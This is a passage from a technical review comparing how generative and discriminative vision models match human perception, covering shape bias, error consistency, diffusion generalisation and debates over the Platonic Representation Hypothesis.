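p_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If both are right 80% of the time, p_exp = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually match on 84% of the images, κ = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

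Imagen had a shape bias of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for people, and the highest error consistency of any model at the time, 0.31. Jaini and colleagues suggested that diffusion training was a crucial factor, because noise hides fine texture before it hides the overall shape. To test this, they trained an ordinary classifier on images with diffusion noise. When the test images also had this noise, its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78. But its error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18, so a stronger shape bias does not necessarily make a model's mistakes more like people's.

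Jaini and colleagues also showed that generators could reconstruct the rabbit–duck drawing as either animal, with each facing the direction people see it facing. This is weaker evidence, because the prompts named the animals and the test used only four ambiguous images.

### The blur explanation

The version of Imagen in these tests took 64 × 64 pixel images, and shrinking a picture to that size removes fine detail, including much of its texture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, therefore removed fine detail from images before giving them to a CLIP model, which is not a generator. The table combines their results with those of Jaini and colleagues.

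| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Parti | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Blurring the test pictures, without any retraining, gave CLIP a higher error consistency than Imagen. Wolff and colleagues think this works because the participants' vision blurred the pictures too. Each picture was shown for only 200 milliseconds, and human vision is relatively insensitive to fine detail at such short durations. A filter based on published measurements of this sensitivity raised CLIP's error consistency to 0.365. This is good support for the explanation because the filter's shape was not derived from the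 participants' answers.

Part of the gain could come from lower accuracy. A model that is always right has an error consistency of zero with everyone, because it makes no errors that could match theirs. Error consistency is therefore easier to raise when a model is about as accurate as people, and blurring reduced CLIP's accuracy to exactly human level. But Imagen's accuracy was almost the same, so accuracy does not explain why blurred CLIP matched people better than Imagen did.

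These results show that generative training is not needed to reach Imagen's scores, but they don't show that the small input size caused those scores, because Wolff and colleagues did not test Imagen with larger images. Input size also cannot explain the strong shape bias of Stable Diffusion (512 × 512 pixels) or Parti (256 × 256). Diffusion noise might explain the bias in Stable Diffusion, but Parti does not use diffusion. Prompting might also explain the bias, because CLIP's shape bias was 0.80 with a single prompt and 0.57 with an average of 80 prompts. Neither Stable Diffusion nor Parti had a higher error consistency than ordinary CLIP, so the claim that generators make unusually humanlike mistakes depends on Imagen alone.

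### Mistakes caused by the decision rule

A diffusion classifier can also make mistakes because of how it adds up errors. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2 with a CLIP model that uses the same text encoder. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell much more than CLIP's when the background changed, and large objects misled it more easily. This makes sense because the classifier adds up errors over the whole picture, and a background or a large object covers more of it.

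The diffusion classifier was less likely than CLIP to attach an attribute to the wrong object. In one test, the models saw a picture of two fruits in their natural colours, such as a strawberry and a banana, and had to choose the colour of one. CLIP chose the other fruit's colour 87% of the time and the diffusion classifier 64% of the time. When the fruits had unnatural colours, these errors fell to 36% for CLIP and 34% for the diffusion classifier. The mistakes therefore depend largely on the usual colours of objects, which a model can learn from its training data.

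Fathi and colleagues found that a model can seem to recognise objects by shape in one test and rely heavily on the background in another. They did not test people, so their results do not show which model is more human-like overall.

### Varying only the training objective

Imagen and CLIP differ in design, size and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of generative learning. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept all three fixed and varied only the balance between a discriminative and a generative training objective. The discriminative objective rewards a network for naming an image's class, and the generative objective rewards it for giving high probability to images like those in the training set.

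They used joint energy-based models, in which one network does both. For an image x, it gives a score f_y for each class y, and the scores determine two probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f)

p(x) ∝ Σ exp(f)

The sums run over all classes. Suppose an image gets a score of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is then e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. Adding 3 to both scores leaves this at 0.88 but multiplies the probability of the image by e³, or about 20. Swapping the two scores makes "dog" the more probable class but leaves the probability of the image unchanged.

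Training maximises a weighted sum:

α·c·(average log p(x)) + (1 − α)·(average log p(y | x))

The factor c keeps the two parts comparable in strength. Training is fully discriminative at α = 0 and fully generative at α = 1. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained models at 11 values of α and compared them with people on six benchmarks. An intermediate value gave the best match on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best α | Does the test at α = 1 need the classification head? |
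|---|---|---|
| Similarity of distorted image patches | 0.6 | No, it uses features from earlier layers |
| Gloss ratings | 0.5 | No, it uses a separately fitted classifier |
| Spread of people's answers for ambiguous images | 0.8 | Yes |
| Error consistency on altered images | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Yes |
| Conflict between shape and texture | About 0.5 to 0.6 | Yes |
| Image regions people find informative | 0.3 | Unclear |

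The last column matters because at α = 1 the classification head, the part of the network that produces the class scores, has not been trained on labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues state that the head is randomly initialised at α = 1, and they leave that model out of one of their analyses of shape bias for this reason. As the cat and dog example shows, fully generative training does not connect a score with the right class. The fully generative model was therefore bound to do badly on the three benchmarks marked "Yes", however human-like its internal features were. A fairer test would fit a new classifier to those features, as the team did for gloss.

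The problem does not affect the discriminative end, so there is still reasonable evidence that adding some generative training helps. The evidence that too much of it hurts comes mainly from the first two benchmarks. On the others, a weakly trained head may also explain part of the decline when α is just below 1.

The gloss result revises the earlier finding that a generative PixelVAE predicted people's ratings better than a classifier. In the new experiment, the fully discriminative model did better than the fully generative one (α = 1), and the model at α = 0.5 outperformed both, as well as retrained versions of the two original networks. The PixelVAE's earlier advantage may therefore have come partly from differences in network design. But energy-based models are hard to train, so the poor result at α = 1 may reflect the limits of this kind of generative model more than those of generative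 learning in general. The new experiment also used only the ratings of 50 surfaces, not the image series that had revealed people's errors about bump height.

On images with conflicting shape and texture, shape bias kept rising with α, to nearly 0.7 among the best mixed models. Middle values of α apparently came out best in the comparison with people because it also took accuracy into account. Chang Ortega and colleagues also altered the conflicting images to make them more probable before classifying them, which increased shape bias when α was at least 0.3 but had almost no effect at α = 0. This weakened fine texture and kept the overall shape, so it may have worked much like the blur in Wolff's experiment, especially as smooth images tend to be more probable. Applying an equally strong blur to the same images would show whether the generative training contributed anything more.

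### From outputs to latent directions

Agreement between a model's outputs and human judgments cannot show that the model has a latent direction for the property being judged. For example, a model could match people's judgments of shadows perfectly without having a single direction that moves a shadow. Versions of the same GAN or VAE with rotated or twisted latent spaces give every image the same probability, so they would match people's judgments equally well. Similarly, one layer of a diffusion model can rotate its activity and the next can undo the rotation without changing the loss.

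The images a model tends to produce limit what its latent directions are likely to do. If mismatched shadows are improbable under the model, random codes should rarely produce them, and a step that stays among typical codes should usually keep objects and shadows consistent. Fukiage's results suggest where this consistency should fail. A direction that turns a teapot should usually turn its shadow too, while one that turns a torus knot may leave the shadow wrong without people noticing. A direction that slightly changes an object's colour may leave the old colour in its reflection, which people would notice. Researchers could test these predictions by finding such directions in one of the 25 generators and asking people to rate the edited images.

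## Agreement between separately trained models

If the structure in a latent space is a quirk of one collection of photographs, a model trained on other photographs should not have it. Agreement between separately trained models is therefore evidence that the structure has a more general source. That evidence is weaker when the models are alike in other ways, because models with no training images in common can still have the same network design, the same training objective and photographs chosen in the same way.

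### Two models with no shared images

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. The two models in each pair had the same design but shared no training images. The team then compared the images that both models generated from the same noise.

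| Training images per model | Faces produced from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near copies of each model's own training images |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with some distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical in both models, and unlike their training images |

Separately trained GANs or VAEs do not turn the same code into the same picture, because many rotations of their codes fit the data equally well. For diffusion models, the training distribution determines the correct score at every noise level, and two models with the same score turn the same noise into the same picture if the sampler is deterministic. Their internal activations can still differ by a rotation, so they need not share any directions in the bottleneck.

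Random subsets of CelebA share the quirks of the full collection, such as its poses, cropping and choice of people, so the experiment rules out the influence of individual photographs but not of the collection as a whole.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* reports similar agreement between models trained on separate sets of 30,000 small face photographs, even when one was a convolutional network and the other a transformer. A formula that uses only the mean and covariance of the pixels predicted much of what the generated faces looked like, and these statistics were almost the same in both sets. When the researchers divided the photographs so that the sets differed in mean or variance, the models agreed much less. This is good evidence that the agreement depends on simple training statistics. The agreement may also be weaker for fine detail than for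 overall layout, because the paper's theory predicts that models need more data to agree on detail.

Separately trained models can agree and still be wrong. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as models trained on different samples becoming nearly identical, and they note that such models could still share errors. They found one such error by training networks on artificial images for which they knew what the best denoiser would do. The networks came close but kept some wave-like patterns that it would have removed. Two networks of the same design could agree on such patterns because of the design.

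### Why diffusion models make new images

A diffusion model with a perfect score for its training set could only copy that set. Suppose the set contains two one-number images, 0 and 10, and the noisy value is 4. The best estimate of the clean value is an average of the training images, in which image x has a weight proportional to

exp(−(4 − x)²/(2σ²))

With a noise level of σ = 10, the weights are about 52% and 48%, and the estimate is 4.75. With σ = 1, the image 0 gets more than 99.99% of the weight. As the noise shrinks, the estimate approaches a training image. A model therefore needs an imperfect score to generate new images, and researchers disagree about why the imperfections are useful.

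*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) attributes the novel images these models generate to the network's design. A convolutional network computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood, a property called locality, and treats all positions in much the same way. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these limits. It compares patches instead of whole images, so distant parts of a picture can come to match patches from different training images. The result is a mosaic whose neighbouring patches fit together.

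After the researchers fitted the patch size at each noise level to the trained networks, this calculation predicted the pixel values of individual generated images with a median R² of 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets. The median fell to about 0.77 for a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture. The theory also offers another explanation for extra limbs. Late in denoising, the patches are too small for one limb to affect another.

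Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the photographs. Take two neighbouring pixels with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and add noise with a variance of 1 to each. The best linear estimate of the first clean pixel, measured from the average, is

0.37 × (first noisy pixel) + 0.28 × (second noisy pixel)

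If the pixels were uncorrelated, the second weight would be zero. If the correlation stayed at 0.9 but the noise variance fell to 0.01, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.04. Whatever its design, a denoiser trained on ordinary photographs should therefore rely mostly on nearby pixels, and on fewer of them as the noise decreases.

Several results support this. On CIFAR-10, a transformer relied on much the same neighbourhoods as a convolutional network, although its attention layers can connect any two parts of an image. On aligned faces, the neighbourhoods changed shape with position, and the estimate for a pixel near one eye also depended on the other eye. Lukoianov and colleagues added a W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 training image, which made all the pixels under the W vary together. A convolutional network trained on these images relied on a W-shaped set of pixels.

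They also tested how well several methods predicted the images generated by a trained convolutional network. The table gives the average R².

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Linear filter based on pixel covariance | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patches shaped by pixel covariance | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second network trained from another random seed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

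The covariance-based patches did better than those of Kamb and Ganguli, whose method scored far lower here than in their own tests, so the set-up evidently affects the scores a great deal. Networks with different seeds agreed much more closely with each other (last row) than with any of the formulas, so pixel covariance is only part of what the networks have in common.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several versions of a convolutional network on the same 1,000 faces and generated images from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, made fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times mostly copied training images, and one that shrinks it twice made distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the faces, although each output pixel still depended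 on an equally large area of the input. This shows that neither the data nor locality alone explains the new images. But Kadkhodaie's models were between copying and generalising when trained on 1,000 images, so the design may matter less with more data.

Levine and Weiss also prove that a linear denoiser can learn only the mean and covariance of its training data. It would therefore generate the same distribution of images after training on either of two very different datasets that share these statistics. This helps reconcile the two sides, because the network's design limits which statistics a model can learn and the data determine their values. It also weakens the argument from agreement. Two models may agree because neither can learn the statistics in which their datasets differ.

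### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some process images and others text. They suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data.

The main evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models on captioned images. For each image-caption pair, researchers find the ten other images closest to the image in the vision model's representation and the ten other captions closest to the caption in the language model's. The score is the share of neighbours that come from the same pairs in both lists. If two of the ten match, the score is 0.2, while unrelated models would score about 0.01 on 1,024 pairs. More capable models have higher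 scores. Most of the vision models in these tests analyse images rather than generate them, so the results are only indirect evidence about the latent spaces of generative models.

Huh and colleagues use colour as an example. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs, each pair at most four pixels apart, and calculated how strongly colours A and B were associated:

log [P(A, B) / (P(A)P(B))]

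If two colours each make up 1% of the pixels, they would form 0.01% of the pairs by chance. If they form 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the association, which is the natural log of that ratio, is 2.3. Placing strongly associated colours close together gave a layout similar to CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look equally different to people. Language models given short sentences with 20 colour words produced a similar layout. As in the proofs about word embeddings, co-occurrence was enough to produce the geometry.

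The researchers grouped the colours in a way that discarded their RGB distances, so the result did not come directly from the image format. But nearby pixels often belong to the same surface, where shading changes gradually, so colours that occur together tend to be physically similar. Almost any reasonable colour space would also place them close together. A harder test would be whether co-occurrence predicts perceived colour differences better than RGB distances do.

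### What the models agree on

Three studies from 2026 disagree about how much of a representation different models share. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can look more alike by chance. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' tables of similarities between all pairs of items. If the models represent each item with many more numbers than there are items, even random representations are nearly perpendicular to one another. Both tables then have high values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so two unrelated models get a high score. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

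To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times and recalculated the best match each time. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ)

Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models, using a calibration that counts scores below a threshold as zero. The CKA score's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They found no agreement on the distances between neighbours. They therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

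You, Jang and colleagues (2026) interpreted that last result differently in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on the sizes of the similarities. To separate these two differences, You and colleagues compared minimum spanning trees. Such a tree joins all the items in the dataset with the shortest possible total length of links, but two models can share a link without agreeing on its length. After calibration, the share of common links also rose with capability.

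You and colleagues then gave each shared relation less weight the more its length differed between the models:

weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/t)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the rescaled distances in the two models, and a smaller t makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. At t = 0.1, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original score and tree overlap to 35%. Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, but their rise with capability also flattened, which is more informative. The models appear to agree much more on relations between items than on exact distances.

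*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenges both studies. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because swapping that link in for a longer one would shorten the tree. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap, and is weak evidence of agreement across the whole dataset.

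Shi and colleagues object to Gröger's study because calibration itself can remove or reverse a trend. Suppose a small pair of models has a CKA score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger pair has a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.20, so the larger pair looks less alike. The threshold tends to come from the layers with the highest chance similarity, which need not be the layers that match best on the real data. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared the middle layers or the last layers, calibration did not change the direction of the trend. Trends within one family depend on a handful of models, but the result still leaves open whether models agree on overall geometry.

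Neighbour overlap has held up best, but its meaning depends on the number of items. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but 0.001% of a million. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that overlap collapsed on larger datasets unless the number of neighbours grew in proportion. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the fact that a fixed number of neighbours is a smaller share of a larger dataset. Two models may therefore agree on the 10,000 images most similar to a photograph of a spaniel without agreeing on the ten most similar.

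### Why agreement with people needs its own test

Human similarity ratings reflect how similar items are as well as their order of similarity, so two models can share every neighbour while at most one of them matches the ratings. Shi and colleagues prove that two training objectives can produce the same order but different relative distances in a simple model of contrastive learning, which places related items close together. With one setting of the model, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 under the first objective become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73 under the second, so the largest is about twice the smallest instead of four times.

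A proof for linear autoencoders trained by an idealised form of gradient descent shows that two runs from different random starting weights almost certainly end with different distances between codes. Penalising large weights removes this difference, but adding more data does not. Some of the theory's predictions failed for ordinary networks that did not meet its assumptions, so the result may not carry over to the autoencoders of image generators. It still shows that the training procedure alone can determine whether models agree about distances.

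Separately trained models can also agree for reasons unrelated to human vision. Many learn from overlapping collections of web images and use similar network designs and objectives. For example, many generators share a bias toward smooth, simple images that does not match people's sense of what is plausible. Agreement also depends on whether researchers compare individual features or whole subspaces, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same network activity can find different features within nearly the same subspace.

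Agreement between vision models and language models is somewhat better evidence about people, because people wrote the text. If a vision model trained without captions groups photographs the same way a language model groups their captions, its grouping matches something in how people describe the photographs. But the groupings may match only by topic. The vision model can place photographs of ships close together, and the language model can do the same with captions about ships, even if neither reflects which ships look alike to people.

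### What a shared representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to the claim that models are converging on reality. Agreement can show that two models organise information in the same way, but it does not determine what their representations are about. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active in response to a dog, but also to a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and its response to the horse is not a mistake. Finding the same state in a second model does not settle whether it represents only dogs, because the second model may respond to the horse as well.

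One reply, developed by Ruth Millikan and others, is that content depends on function. A state represents dogs if its function is to help the system respond to dogs. In the original version, evolution gives states their functions, which would leave neural networks without any. Nicholas Shea argues that functions can also come from learning and design, if a state reliably contributes to the system's success. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a representation.

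They cite Gröger's calibration as a practical example of Fodor's problem, but the connection is loose. Calibration removes similarity that would occur by chance, whereas Fodor's problem remains even if two models agree perfectly and for good reason. The objection is also less serious for the narrower claim that the order in a latent space matches human similarity judgments, because researchers can test this without first deciding what the codes represent.

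Finding the same direction in separately trained models does not show what the direction represents. Suppose two face generators trained on different photographs both have a direction that makes faces look older. Moving along it may also add grey hair, wrinkles and glasses in both models. The direction could represent age or this group of features, and finding it in a third generator would not show which. A better test would use faces in which these features conflict with age, such as a young person with grey hair, and examine how later layers use the direction.
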